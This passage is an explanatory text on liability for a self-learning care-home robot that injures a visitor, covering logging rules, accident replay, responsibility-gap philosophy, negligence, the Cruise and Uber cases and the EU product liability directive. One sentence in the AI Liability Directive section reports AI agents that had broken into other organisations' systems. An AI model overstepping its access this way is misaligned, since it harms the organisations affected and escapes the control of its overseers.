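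Sixteen updates can be combined in 65,536 ways, but engineers can't build most of these combinations because each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced. They can still test the sequence of stored versions. If the contact rate jumped once and stayed high, they can find the update responsible in four tests by halving the range of versions each time. If the rate rose gradually or fluctuated, they may have to test every version.

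### What the law requires machines to record

None of the following rules expressly requires anyone to keep a copy of the learned state.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it preserve the learned state? |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules on driving systems | Time-stamped events and detailed data around a trigger, including images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after | No |
| Machinery Regulation, control systems generally | A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload | No, it identifies versions |
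| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving systems | Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, for one year after collection | No, it records decisions |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of relevant events, which users of the system keep for at least six months | Not expressly |

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require a data storage system for automated driving, which Chen and Hynd compare to an aircraft's black box. It logs whether the driving system was in control, whether it prompted a person to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and whether it detected a collision or a severe fault. Unlike an ordinary crash recorder, it is also meant to capture collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

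The drafters added the interval for images late. An amendment made images mandatory in the UN regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and UNECE describes a matching amendment of May 2026 for the parallel global text. Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer may store the data on or off the vehicle, but investigators must be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard. The manufacturer must also supply information that helps people interpret the data, according to Sidley's analysis of the draft.

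Fourteen seconds of images are a clear improvement, but they can't show what a car learned the month before. The UN group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022) that the system's primary aim was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. It was not designed mainly for assigning liability.

For the care home's robot, the Machinery Regulation applies instead, but the records it requires have gaps. The five-year log lists versions of safety software "uploaded" after sale, and it is unclear whether a robot that adjusts its own parameters overnight has uploaded anything. If the manufacturer treated passing distance as a matter of comfort, the model that controls it may not count as safety software either. Another, broader rule in Annex III requires a machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration.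 That could include an overnight change, but a record that the change happened would not preserve the earlier version.

The one-year period may also be too short. Data from June 2027 could disappear in June 2028, before a slow dispute reaches court. The regulation provides for both logs only so that a manufacturer can show a national authority that it complies, when the authority gives reasons for its request. The visitor would need another way to get the logs, such as a court order for disclosure under product liability law.

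The AI Act's logs serve wider purposes. They must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let users monitor the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, which reproduces the text. Users must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide.

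appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't list the specific data to log. The institute suggests giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that someone can reconstruct how a model was developed. The European Commission's *Recital 71* also calls for up-to-date technical documentation of training and testing. These records explain how a model learned, but they are a weak substitute for the model itself, because retraining on the same data may not produce the same parameters, and the data may no longer exist.

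Article 73, on serious incidents, contains the most useful rule for a learning machine. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Letting the system keep learning would seem to defeat the rule's purpose, although the article does not mention learning.

These duties will apply to machinery only through replacement safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires those safeguards by August 2028, and they must reflect the Act's rules on logs and serious incidents. For an accident in June 2027, the care home would have to rely on the Machinery Regulation and on its contract. A contract could require the manufacturer to archive every version and to suspend learning after an injury.

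### The Cruise accident of October 2023

Good records don't help much if a company discloses them selectively. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

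The car's cameras recorded the dragging, and Cruise staff knew about it before they met regulators the next day. They played or tried to play the video but did not point out the dragging, and the company left it out of its written reports to the road safety agency NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that staff had intended to mislead them.

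California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

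The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing the permits did far more damage. The threat of losing a permit may therefore encourage disclosure better than a fine, at least where a regulator has issued one it can withdraw. A care home robot usually has no such permit. Its manufacturer could also leave out much more than a few seconds of video, because outsiders can watch a recording but need the right tools to read a model's parameters. This is a strong reason to give an independent expert a complete copy before anyone selects what to show.

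### Replaying the care home accident

Suppose the investigator switches off learning that evening and copies the robot's full state. The copy's checksum matches that of the version stored eight days earlier, and the manufacturer supplies the version as sold. The investigator measures the robot's worn parts, builds a simulation of the corridor, and runs the copy and the version as sold from the same 100 starting situations, which differ slightly in where the visitor stands and how she moves.

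The version as sold makes contact twice and the June version 31 times. If the two versions were equally dangerous, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million such tests. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence ranges for the contact rate are wide, running from about 0.2% to 7% for the version as sold and from 22% to 41% for the June version.

These figures also say something about the accident itself. The version as sold hits the visitor in only 2 of the situations, so at most 2 of the June version's 31 contacts would have happened anyway. For a contact drawn from these situations, the chance that the old version would have avoided it is therefore at least

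(31 − 2) / 31 ≈ 94%

Using the least favourable end of each confidence range, 7% and 22%, lowers the figure to about 68%. If the simulation is accurate and the real accident resembles the simulated situations, the accident probably would not have happened without the changes since the sale.

The 69 safe runs don't rule out the June version as the cause of the accident. An investigator who replayed it only once would probably have seen it pass the visitor safely. The 2 contacts also matter, because the manufacturer can use them to argue truthfully that the robot it sold might also have hit her.

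So far, the comparison shows only the combined effect of everything that changed between February and June. To test whether the shorter distance was responsible, the investigator can rerun the June version but force it to stay half a metre away. If contacts fall from 31 to about 2, the distance explains nearly all of the added risk. If they stay near 31, the cause is something else the robot learned, such as taking corners faster.

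Investigators should test the robot's physical condition in the same way. Suppose its brakes were worn, and the simulation ran both versions with the brakes in that state. If the June version makes contact only 4 times when rerun with new brakes, the accident probably required both the learned behaviour and the wear. The care home's maintenance records would then matter as much as the manufacturer's update history.

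## Judging whether a person was at fault

Judging from the replay, the robot probably hit the visitor because of what it had learned since the sale, but that alone doesn't mean anyone was careless. To judge fault, we have to compare what each person did with what that person could and should have done. Some philosophers argue that this comparison fails for a self-learning machine, because nobody could have done better.

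### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) imagined an accident that closely resembles the one in the care home. An advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO can adjust its own walk. It learns by experimenting that galloping makes its battery last longer, and it injures a small child while running around the flat. Matthias asked whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody.

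He concluded that it may be nobody, for the following reasons:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The familiar division of responsibility between them rests on this transfer.
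3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do. Learning by trial and error also makes some mistakes unavoidable, however well the engineers work.
4. The operator can't always compensate by watching, because the machine may be too fast or have better information than the person.
5. Neither of them therefore has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

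Matthias also thought society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks like planetary exploration or traffic control. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, so he meant his conclusion to cover both blame and liability.

### Responsibility without control

A person can be responsible for harm without having control when it happens. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann think three conditions are enough for responsibility: the person helped cause the harm, made a considered decision, and knew or should have known what might happen. Someone who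 releases a self-learning machine can meet all three without being able to control it.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, give a different reason to question whether responsibility requires full knowledge and control. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people, too, often don't fully know what they are doing or fully control it. If such limits ruled out responsibility, we could hardly hold anyone responsible for anything, even when no robot is involved.

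Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a responsibility gap can remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences, so whether there is a gap depends on how specific the foresight must be. The owner of a self-driving car doesn't know when or where it will crash, but does know that it might hit a cyclist, and Lauwaert and Oimann consider that enough foresight. They also name the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible. That seems too hard on the care home. Its manager should know that a delivery robot can bump into people, but the manufacturer was much better placed to know that the robot might learn to pass them more closely.

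### How much control learning removes

A manufacturer can't predict every movement of a learning robot, as Matthias says, but its engineers can still fit a locked scanner that stops the robot half a metre from a person. Matthias dismissed statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. Requiring a guarantee is too strict. Nobody can guarantee that a car's brakes will never fail, yet we still blame a manufacturer that skipped the brake tests.

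Matthias also made a concession that weakens his conclusion. In another of his examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. He thought it unjust to blame the manufacturer for that wait, but admitted in a footnote that it might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly describing their dangers. We would then be judging an earlier human decision instead of the machine's behaviour, and we can judge the decision to sell the care home's robot in the same way. Matthias replied that there might have been no safer system to sell. That may be true of a rover on Mars, but a manufacturer of delivery robots can sell one that stays locked between updates.

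The premise about supervision is convincing for the last 0.3 seconds before a collision, but much less convincing for a change that lasted eight days.

Responsibility can also be hard to find for reasons other than learning. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm that no individual could have predicted or prevented. Philosophers call this "the problem of many hands". Learning makes it worse by adding contributors, such as other drivers whose data shaped a car's behaviour, and by making the resulting behaviour harder to understand.

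### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that when nobody is responsible by the usual standards for military robots that set their own goals, someone could still agree to be. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a person of high standing publicly agrees to answer for whatever the robots do in exchange for the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens concede that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, but they argue that informed consent makes it fair. They don't endorse the weapons themselves.

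A robot manufacturer could appoint a director who agrees to answer for every update. The director would then have a strong personal reason to insist on tests. The agreement would determine who has to answer for an accident, but not whether anyone did something wrong. The arrangement would also be unfair if the company gave the role to a junior engineer who needed the job and had no power to block an update.

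Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people may have to answer for harm even without such an agreement. His main example is a lorry driver who takes every reasonable precaution but, through bad luck, runs over a child. We would be appalled if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener concludes that people are morally answerable for harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. The driver owes the family an explanation and perhaps an apology, though he can still avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

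On this view, an accident with a learning machine leaves too many responsible people rather than too few, since software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all have to answer for it. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. The visitor might value an honest explanation from the robot's engineers, but it would not cover her 60,000 euros of damage.

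### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that the supposed gap rests on a confusion. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap whether or not we can trace the harm to a human. If we can, that human is responsible. If we can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility might apply to machines.

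Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly conclude that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine. They see the real problem as building machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare learning machines to bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They accept that nobody may be culpable for some accidents, provided that the risk is as low as technically feasible and society also minimises the risk to each individual. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this takes for granted the answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care in designing a learning robot. Engineers have long-established standards for designing bridges carefully, but the standards for learning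 robots are still in dispute.

The sceptics seem mostly right about blame. When a learning robot injures someone, there is usually an earlier decision to examine, and we can ask whether the people who made it were careless. If they were not, Tigard's argument does little for the injured person, because she has suffered a loss whether or not her wish to blame someone makes sense. The debate has not ended, and in February 2026 *Robots and AI are not one moral category* still described responsibility gaps as well known in cases where designers and operators could not reasonably foresee what a robot would do.

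### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides have defined the problem too narrowly. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | The engineers, the supplier and the staff each have a good excuse for not preventing the 0.3 m distance |
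| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A nurse who works with the robot can't tell the visitor's family why it passed so closely |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to citizens | A city runs the home, but its contractor keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers think only about delivery times and regard safety as someone else's job |

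Matthias wrote about culpability, but finding a culpable person would not help the nurse explain the robot, and compensating the visitor would not make the engineers think about safety. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against relying only on new liability laws or only on more explainable software. They want designers to align the machine and the organisation around it with human reasons and abilities, an approach called "meaningful human control".

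The active responsibility gap seems the most important of the four for a self-learning device because it is the only one that people can close before an accident. For example, they can make one engineer responsible for measuring how closely each new version of the device passes people.

### The wish to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that robots will also create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and robots will cause more of the harm as they do more work. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that would make punishment deserved, and its makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent about it.

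The danger of this gap is that the public or a court will pick a scapegoat. As Danaher acknowledges, the gap does not mean that a guilty person escapes. He thinks missing compensation is easier to deal with because the law can make someone pay without proof of fault, whereas a person can deserve punishment for what someone else did only if they had some control or influence over it.

People may also direct their anger at the machine. Danaher cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. He worries that companies could exploit this by designing robots that attract the blame their makers deserve.

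Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will carry the burden of that choice, and leaving it to a machine might spare her. This argument doesn't help the manufacturer of the care home's robot, because nobody had to choose between two terrible outcomes when the robot started passing people at 0.3 m.

### What negligence requires

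Courts don't usually require proof that anyone had full control of a machine. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a person who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant had to take care not to injure people in the claimant's position.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the injury, which usually means that the injury would not have happened without it.
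- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

German law, which would govern the care home accident, arranges these elements differently but has a similar rule. Under Section 823 of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person without legal justification must compensate them for the damage.

It would be easy to prove that the manufacturer owed a duty of care. As Danaher notes, the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson* established in 1932 that a manufacturer can owe this duty to someone who did not buy the product. The damage is also clear. Most of the dispute would be about whether the manufacturer breached its duty and whether the breach caused the damage.

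*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes US cases about self-driving cars in which courts treated the car as an object and examined the driver, the company behind the driving system and others in the supply chain, such as the dealer. The care home's robot would not be a defendant either, but a court could examine the people and companies involved with it in a similar way.

| Defendant | Questions about care | Useful evidence |
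|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Did it limit what the robot could learn, test updates near people, follow up reports from customers and withdraw bad versions? | Risk assessment, test results, update history |
| Care home | Did it choose a suitable robot, train its staff, act on complaints and give someone the authority to stop the robot? | Training records, rotas, complaints |
| Supervisor | Did she notice the change, or should she have? Could she have stopped the robot or reported it? | Screen logs, messages, the number of machines she was watching |

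In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would reduce the probability of injury, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that thirty passes by a test dummy cost 300 euros per update, and that skipping them adds a 2% chance of a 60,000-euro injury. The expected loss is 1,200 euros, so it is careless to skip the test. If the added chance is only 0.2%, the expected loss is 120 euros, and the formula does not require the test.

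Judges rarely do this arithmetic, but many weigh the same factors. For a learning robot, P is the hardest to estimate. A manufacturer that has never measured passing distances doesn't know how often they shrink, and a court may well consider that ignorance careless in itself.

### When nobody could have foreseen the behaviour

A negligence claim usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the injury, so it can fail when the injury resulted from behaviour the device learned. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whose argument Danaher summarises, thinks learning robots will act in ways their manufacturers could not reasonably have expected.

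Suppose the care home's robot learned to speed up whenever it heard the dinner bell, because the corridor is usually empty then. One evening a visitor leaves late and the robot hits her. The manufacturer had tested the robot thirty times with a dummy, but never with the bell ringing, so it found nothing wrong. The visitor would struggle to name a reasonable test that would have revealed this behavior.

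The defence that harm was unforeseeable depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him. The House of Lords ruled for the boy in 1963 because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. Similarly, anyone can foresee that a moving robot may hit someone in a corridor, even if it is hard to foresee that the robot will speed up at the sound of a bell.

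The visitor would therefore do better to base her claim on what the manufacturer failed to do than on the robot's strange habit. A locked scanner would have stopped the robot with or without the bell, so she could argue that the manufacturer failed to limit the robot. If other customers had reported sudden bursts of speed, she could argue that it failed to monitor its products. If it had never tested the robot near people, it would have to show that a proper test would have missed the danger before it could use that as an excuse.

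What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. A careful manufacturer may not foresee the first accident of a new kind, but it should foresee the same accident a year later. By February 2027, a manufacturer will find it hard to say that it had no reason to think about hazards from what a machine learns, because the Machinery Regulation requires it to assess the hazards of the machine's intended evolution.

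### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel as the safety driver. The NTSB concluded that Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. Vasquez maintained that she had only been listening to the show.

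The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive while Uber's software was driving, so the company relied on the safety driver to step in during an emergency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Managers could review recordings of the safety drivers but rarely did.

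The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its safety drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk.

In March 2019, the prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody else was convicted. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no civil court ruled on the company's share of the fault.

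Criminal guilt often requires more than the carelessness that is enough for civil liability. For negligent homicide, Arizona law requires a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take. A prosecutor can easily explain to a jury why a safety driver shouldn't look at her phone, but it is much harder to prove a crime that consists of several management decisions by different people, each of which may look defensible on its own.

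The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the nearest human when a complex system fails. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers. Vasquez fits the description only in part, because she neglected a clear duty and the blame had some basis. But Uber had removed her colleague and left her alone with a task that people are known to do badly, and only she was convicted of a crime.

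*Care ethics and the transformation of care* applies Elish's idea to care robots and argues that when designers, operators and institutions all share responsibility, no one in particular attends to the person in need. In the care home, the nearest human would be the supervisor on duty that day. Her employer may have to pay for her carelessness in a civil case, which gives her some protection, but she would have to serve any criminal sentence herself.

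### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Someone who sues for fault has to prove what happened inside a machine that another person built. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. Under the draft, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If the defendant refused, the court would presume a breach of the relevant duty of care.

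The draft also included a rebuttable presumption of causation. The claimant would have to prove that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and that the system's output had caused the damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court considered this influence excessively difficult to prove.

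If the manufacturer of the care home's device had breached a legal duty to test updates near people, the court could have presumed that this breach led to the close pass. The visitor would still have had to prove that the close pass caused her fall. If the manufacturer had taken proper care, it would have owed her no compensation.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the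 development and testing of AI. She argued that AI companies should be held liable in the same way as a manufacturer whose phone charger explodes.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment of the AI Act, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had also repeatedly called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous AI agents. Centre-right members also differ among themselves. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, lists the German centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

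Neither side's argument fits the withdrawn directive very well. The manufacturer of an exploding charger has to pay even if it was careful, whereas the directive would have kept the requirement of fault. Kokalari is right that the AI Act contains many duties, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, and its high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The debate was also largely about AI companies' models, including agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, so a new law written for those cases might do little to help someone hit by a robot.

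### Fault in the care home

Suppose the records show that the manufacturer tested each update only for delivery times. Nobody set a minimum distance between the robot and people or measured how close it came to them. This looks like a breach, because the danger was foreseeable from the way the robot earned its score and the manufacturer could have tested for it at little expense.

The visitor would also have to show that the failure to test caused the injury. Thirty passes by a dummy would almost certainly have revealed a change of 20 cm, and the manufacturer could then have restored the version as sold. In the replay, this version had at least a 94% chance of avoiding the collision, or about 68% on the least favourable assumptions. An English court would accept either figure, because it asks only whether the breach more probably than not caused the injury. A German judge normally has to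 be convinced without serious doubt, so 68% would probably be too low.

German law helps the visitor in another way. Since a 1968 judgment about contaminated chicken vaccine, German courts have required a manufacturer to prove that it was not careless once the injured person has proved that a defect from the manufacturer's area of responsibility caused the damage. The manufacturer would answer that the 0.3 m distance arose in the care home, months after the sale. The visitor could reply that the real defect was the missing limit, which the device had lacked from the first day.

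The case against the care home depends on what its staff knew. If nobody had complained and the home had followed the instructions, it probably took enough care. If a nurse reported on the third day that the robot was passing too close to people and the manager did nothing, the home was careless. Causation would also be easier to prove against the home than against the manufacturer, because locking the robot in a storeroom would have prevented the collision, whichever version it was running.

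The supervisor has the best defence. Her screen showed a robot working normally, and nobody had told her to watch its passing distance. A claim against her might fail even if she had been looking at her phone all week. If the home later repeats the test in which the robot passes a dummy at 0.3 m, and only four in ten attentive supervisors notice within eight days, her inattention probably made no difference.

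A prosecutor could investigate negligent bodily injury, but German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies. The prosecutor would have to find a particular engineer or manager who could and should have ordered the test, and who would have prevented the injury by doing so. So the visitor could win her civil claim against the manufacturer without anyone being convicted. If the manufacturer had limited, tested and monitored the robot properly, and the staff had no warning, her fault claim would fail against all of them. She would have to cover the 60,000 euros herself, unless she could claim from someone without proving fault.

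## Claiming from the manufacturer under EU law

The visitor may be able to recover her 60,000 euros from the robot's manufacturer. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, entitles people to compensation when a defective product injures them, even if nobody was careless. The visitor has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Her main difficulty is that the robot learned its dangerous behaviour after the manufacturer had sold it.

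### Checking that the directive applies

The directive covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The European Union corrected this date in May 2026. The original text covered products supplied after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covered those supplied before 9 December, so neither covered a product supplied on that day.

Which law applies depends on when the manufacturer supplied the individual robot, not on when it launched the model. The care home bought its robot in February 2027, but the old law would apply if the manufacturer had delivered that robot to a German dealer in November 2026. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that it was disputed under the old law whether software was a product at all.

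Learning might bring an older robot under the new law. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat a product as new once it has been substantially modified. If the modification results from "the continuous learning of an AI system", the product counts as new from the moment of the change. A robot sold in 2025 that learns something dangerous in 2028 could therefore fall under the new rules, but only if a court accepts that the change was substantial.

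Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, can claim. The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

The visitor can claim her medical costs and lost earnings, and German law also allows compensation for pain and suffering. If her health insurer has paid for an operation, that part of the claim may pass to the insurer. If she fell on a laptop that she used both privately and for work, she could claim for the laptop but not for the work files on it. The care home can't use the directive to claim for a door that the robot damaged, because the home is not a natural person.

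The directive also removes limits on a manufacturer's total liability. Germany used to cap liability for injuries from the same defect at 85 million euros. About 1,400 accidents like the visitor's would have reached that cap, and any more would have reduced each victim's share. A cap matters more with fleet learning, because one bad update can injure people in many buildings. According to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2026), the industry federation BDI objects to the removal of the caps, among other changes, because it believes they tilt a balanced system against industry. The European Parliament and Council argue in the recitals that a cap would undermine the protection of injured people. Without a cap, manufacturers of large fleets face a bigger risk, but they also decide how many robots receive an update at once.

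### Which countries have adopted it

EU states had to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. They may not give injured people more or less protection than the directive does, unless it permits an exception.

Germany met the deadline. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the new law on 8 October 2026, and it was officially published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law applies from 9 December and is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

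Such a delay can hurt claimants, because a directive generally creates no duties between private parties until the state has written it into national law. An Austrian visitor might have to sue under the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline.

### Finding someone to sue

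The robot's manufacturer is the obvious defendant. The supplier of the control model can also be liable, as a component manufacturer, if a defect in the model made the robot defective. Components include software and any connected digital service that the robot needs to perform one of its functions. The visitor can seek compensation from both companies, which may then dispute how to divide the cost. If the model was free, open-source software developed outside any business, only the robot's manufacturer is liable for the model's defects.

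When the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the visitor can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue the fulfilment company, which handles tasks such as storage and dispatch. A dealer is liable only when she can't identify any of these parties in the EU and the dealer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace if an average consumer would think the marketplace itself was supplying the robot.

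Lawyers for both businesses and consumers welcome this list. At a parliamentary hearing on the German bill in April 2026, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026), Rupert Bellinghausen of the German Bar Association said he thought claimants would now have a good chance of always finding someone to hold liable. Gabriele Bernhardt of a regional consumer advice centre warned that a representative without money is little use to an injured person, and she wanted foreign manufacturers to fund their representatives. The directive does not require this, so before relying on a representative, a claimant should find out whether it can pay.

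An operator that only uses a robot, such as the care home, is not liable under the directive, although it may still be liable for its own carelessness. An operator counts as a manufacturer if it builds a robot for its own use, sells one under its own name or, in some circumstances, substantially modifies one.

### Proving a defect in a robot that learns

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, not what a particular person expected. It must consider all the circumstances, including the needs of the people for whom the product is intended. A robot for a care home should therefore be safe around people who are slow, unsteady or hard of hearing.

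A warning in the manual can't make an otherwise defective robot safe. The recitals also treat lapses of concentration as foreseeable, so the manufacturer can't defend a dangerous robot by assuming that its supervisor will never lose concentration.

The court must also consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning. The European Parliament and Council explain that people may legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, and that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

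An injury from learned behaviour doesn't by itself prove a defect, though that recital could suggest it does. Article 7 only lists learning among the circumstances to consider, and a recital can't replace the article it helps to interpret. Suppose the robot learns a new route and someone reading her phone walks into it while it is standing still. Her injury results from learned behaviour, yet the robot may be as safe as anyone could expect.

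The visitor can describe the defect in two ways. She can say that the June version passed people too closely. The manufacturer would answer that people pass each other at 0.3 m in corridors every day, and she would point to the replays, in which the June version made contact far more often than the version as sold. Or she can say that the robot was defective from the first day because nothing stopped it from learning to come closer. The second argument is stronger because the manufacturer can't say that the defect arose after the sale.

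A product can be defective simply because it breaks a safety law. If the manufacturer had defined half a metre as a safety limit, a robot that learned to ignore that limit would violate the Machinery Regulation and so lack the safety that the law requires.

If the manufacturer releases a better version after the accident, that alone doesn't make the old version defective. A court must take a recall into account, but it doesn't presume a defect because of one. This protects manufacturers that correct faults quickly. Otherwise, they might hesitate for fear of supplying evidence against themselves.

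For especially risky products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, the recitals allow a court to find one item defective because another from the same production series was defective. Even if a court extended this rule to care robots, it would work poorly for defects that arise from on-device learning, because two robots from the same series may have learned different things. It would still work for a missing limit, which every robot in the series would share.

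### Getting the evidence

The visitor can't see the robot's versions or the manufacturer's test results, but Article 9 lets her ask the court for them. She must already have started a case and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Medical records, a witness and security camera footage of the collision would probably be enough. The court then orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.

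A manufacturer may have to compile its existing information into new documents, and the court can require it to present complex evidence in an understandable form. For example, a judge could understand a table of passing distances for each version, but not a file with three billion parameters. The manufacturer can also request evidence, such as records of the visitor's earlier falls.

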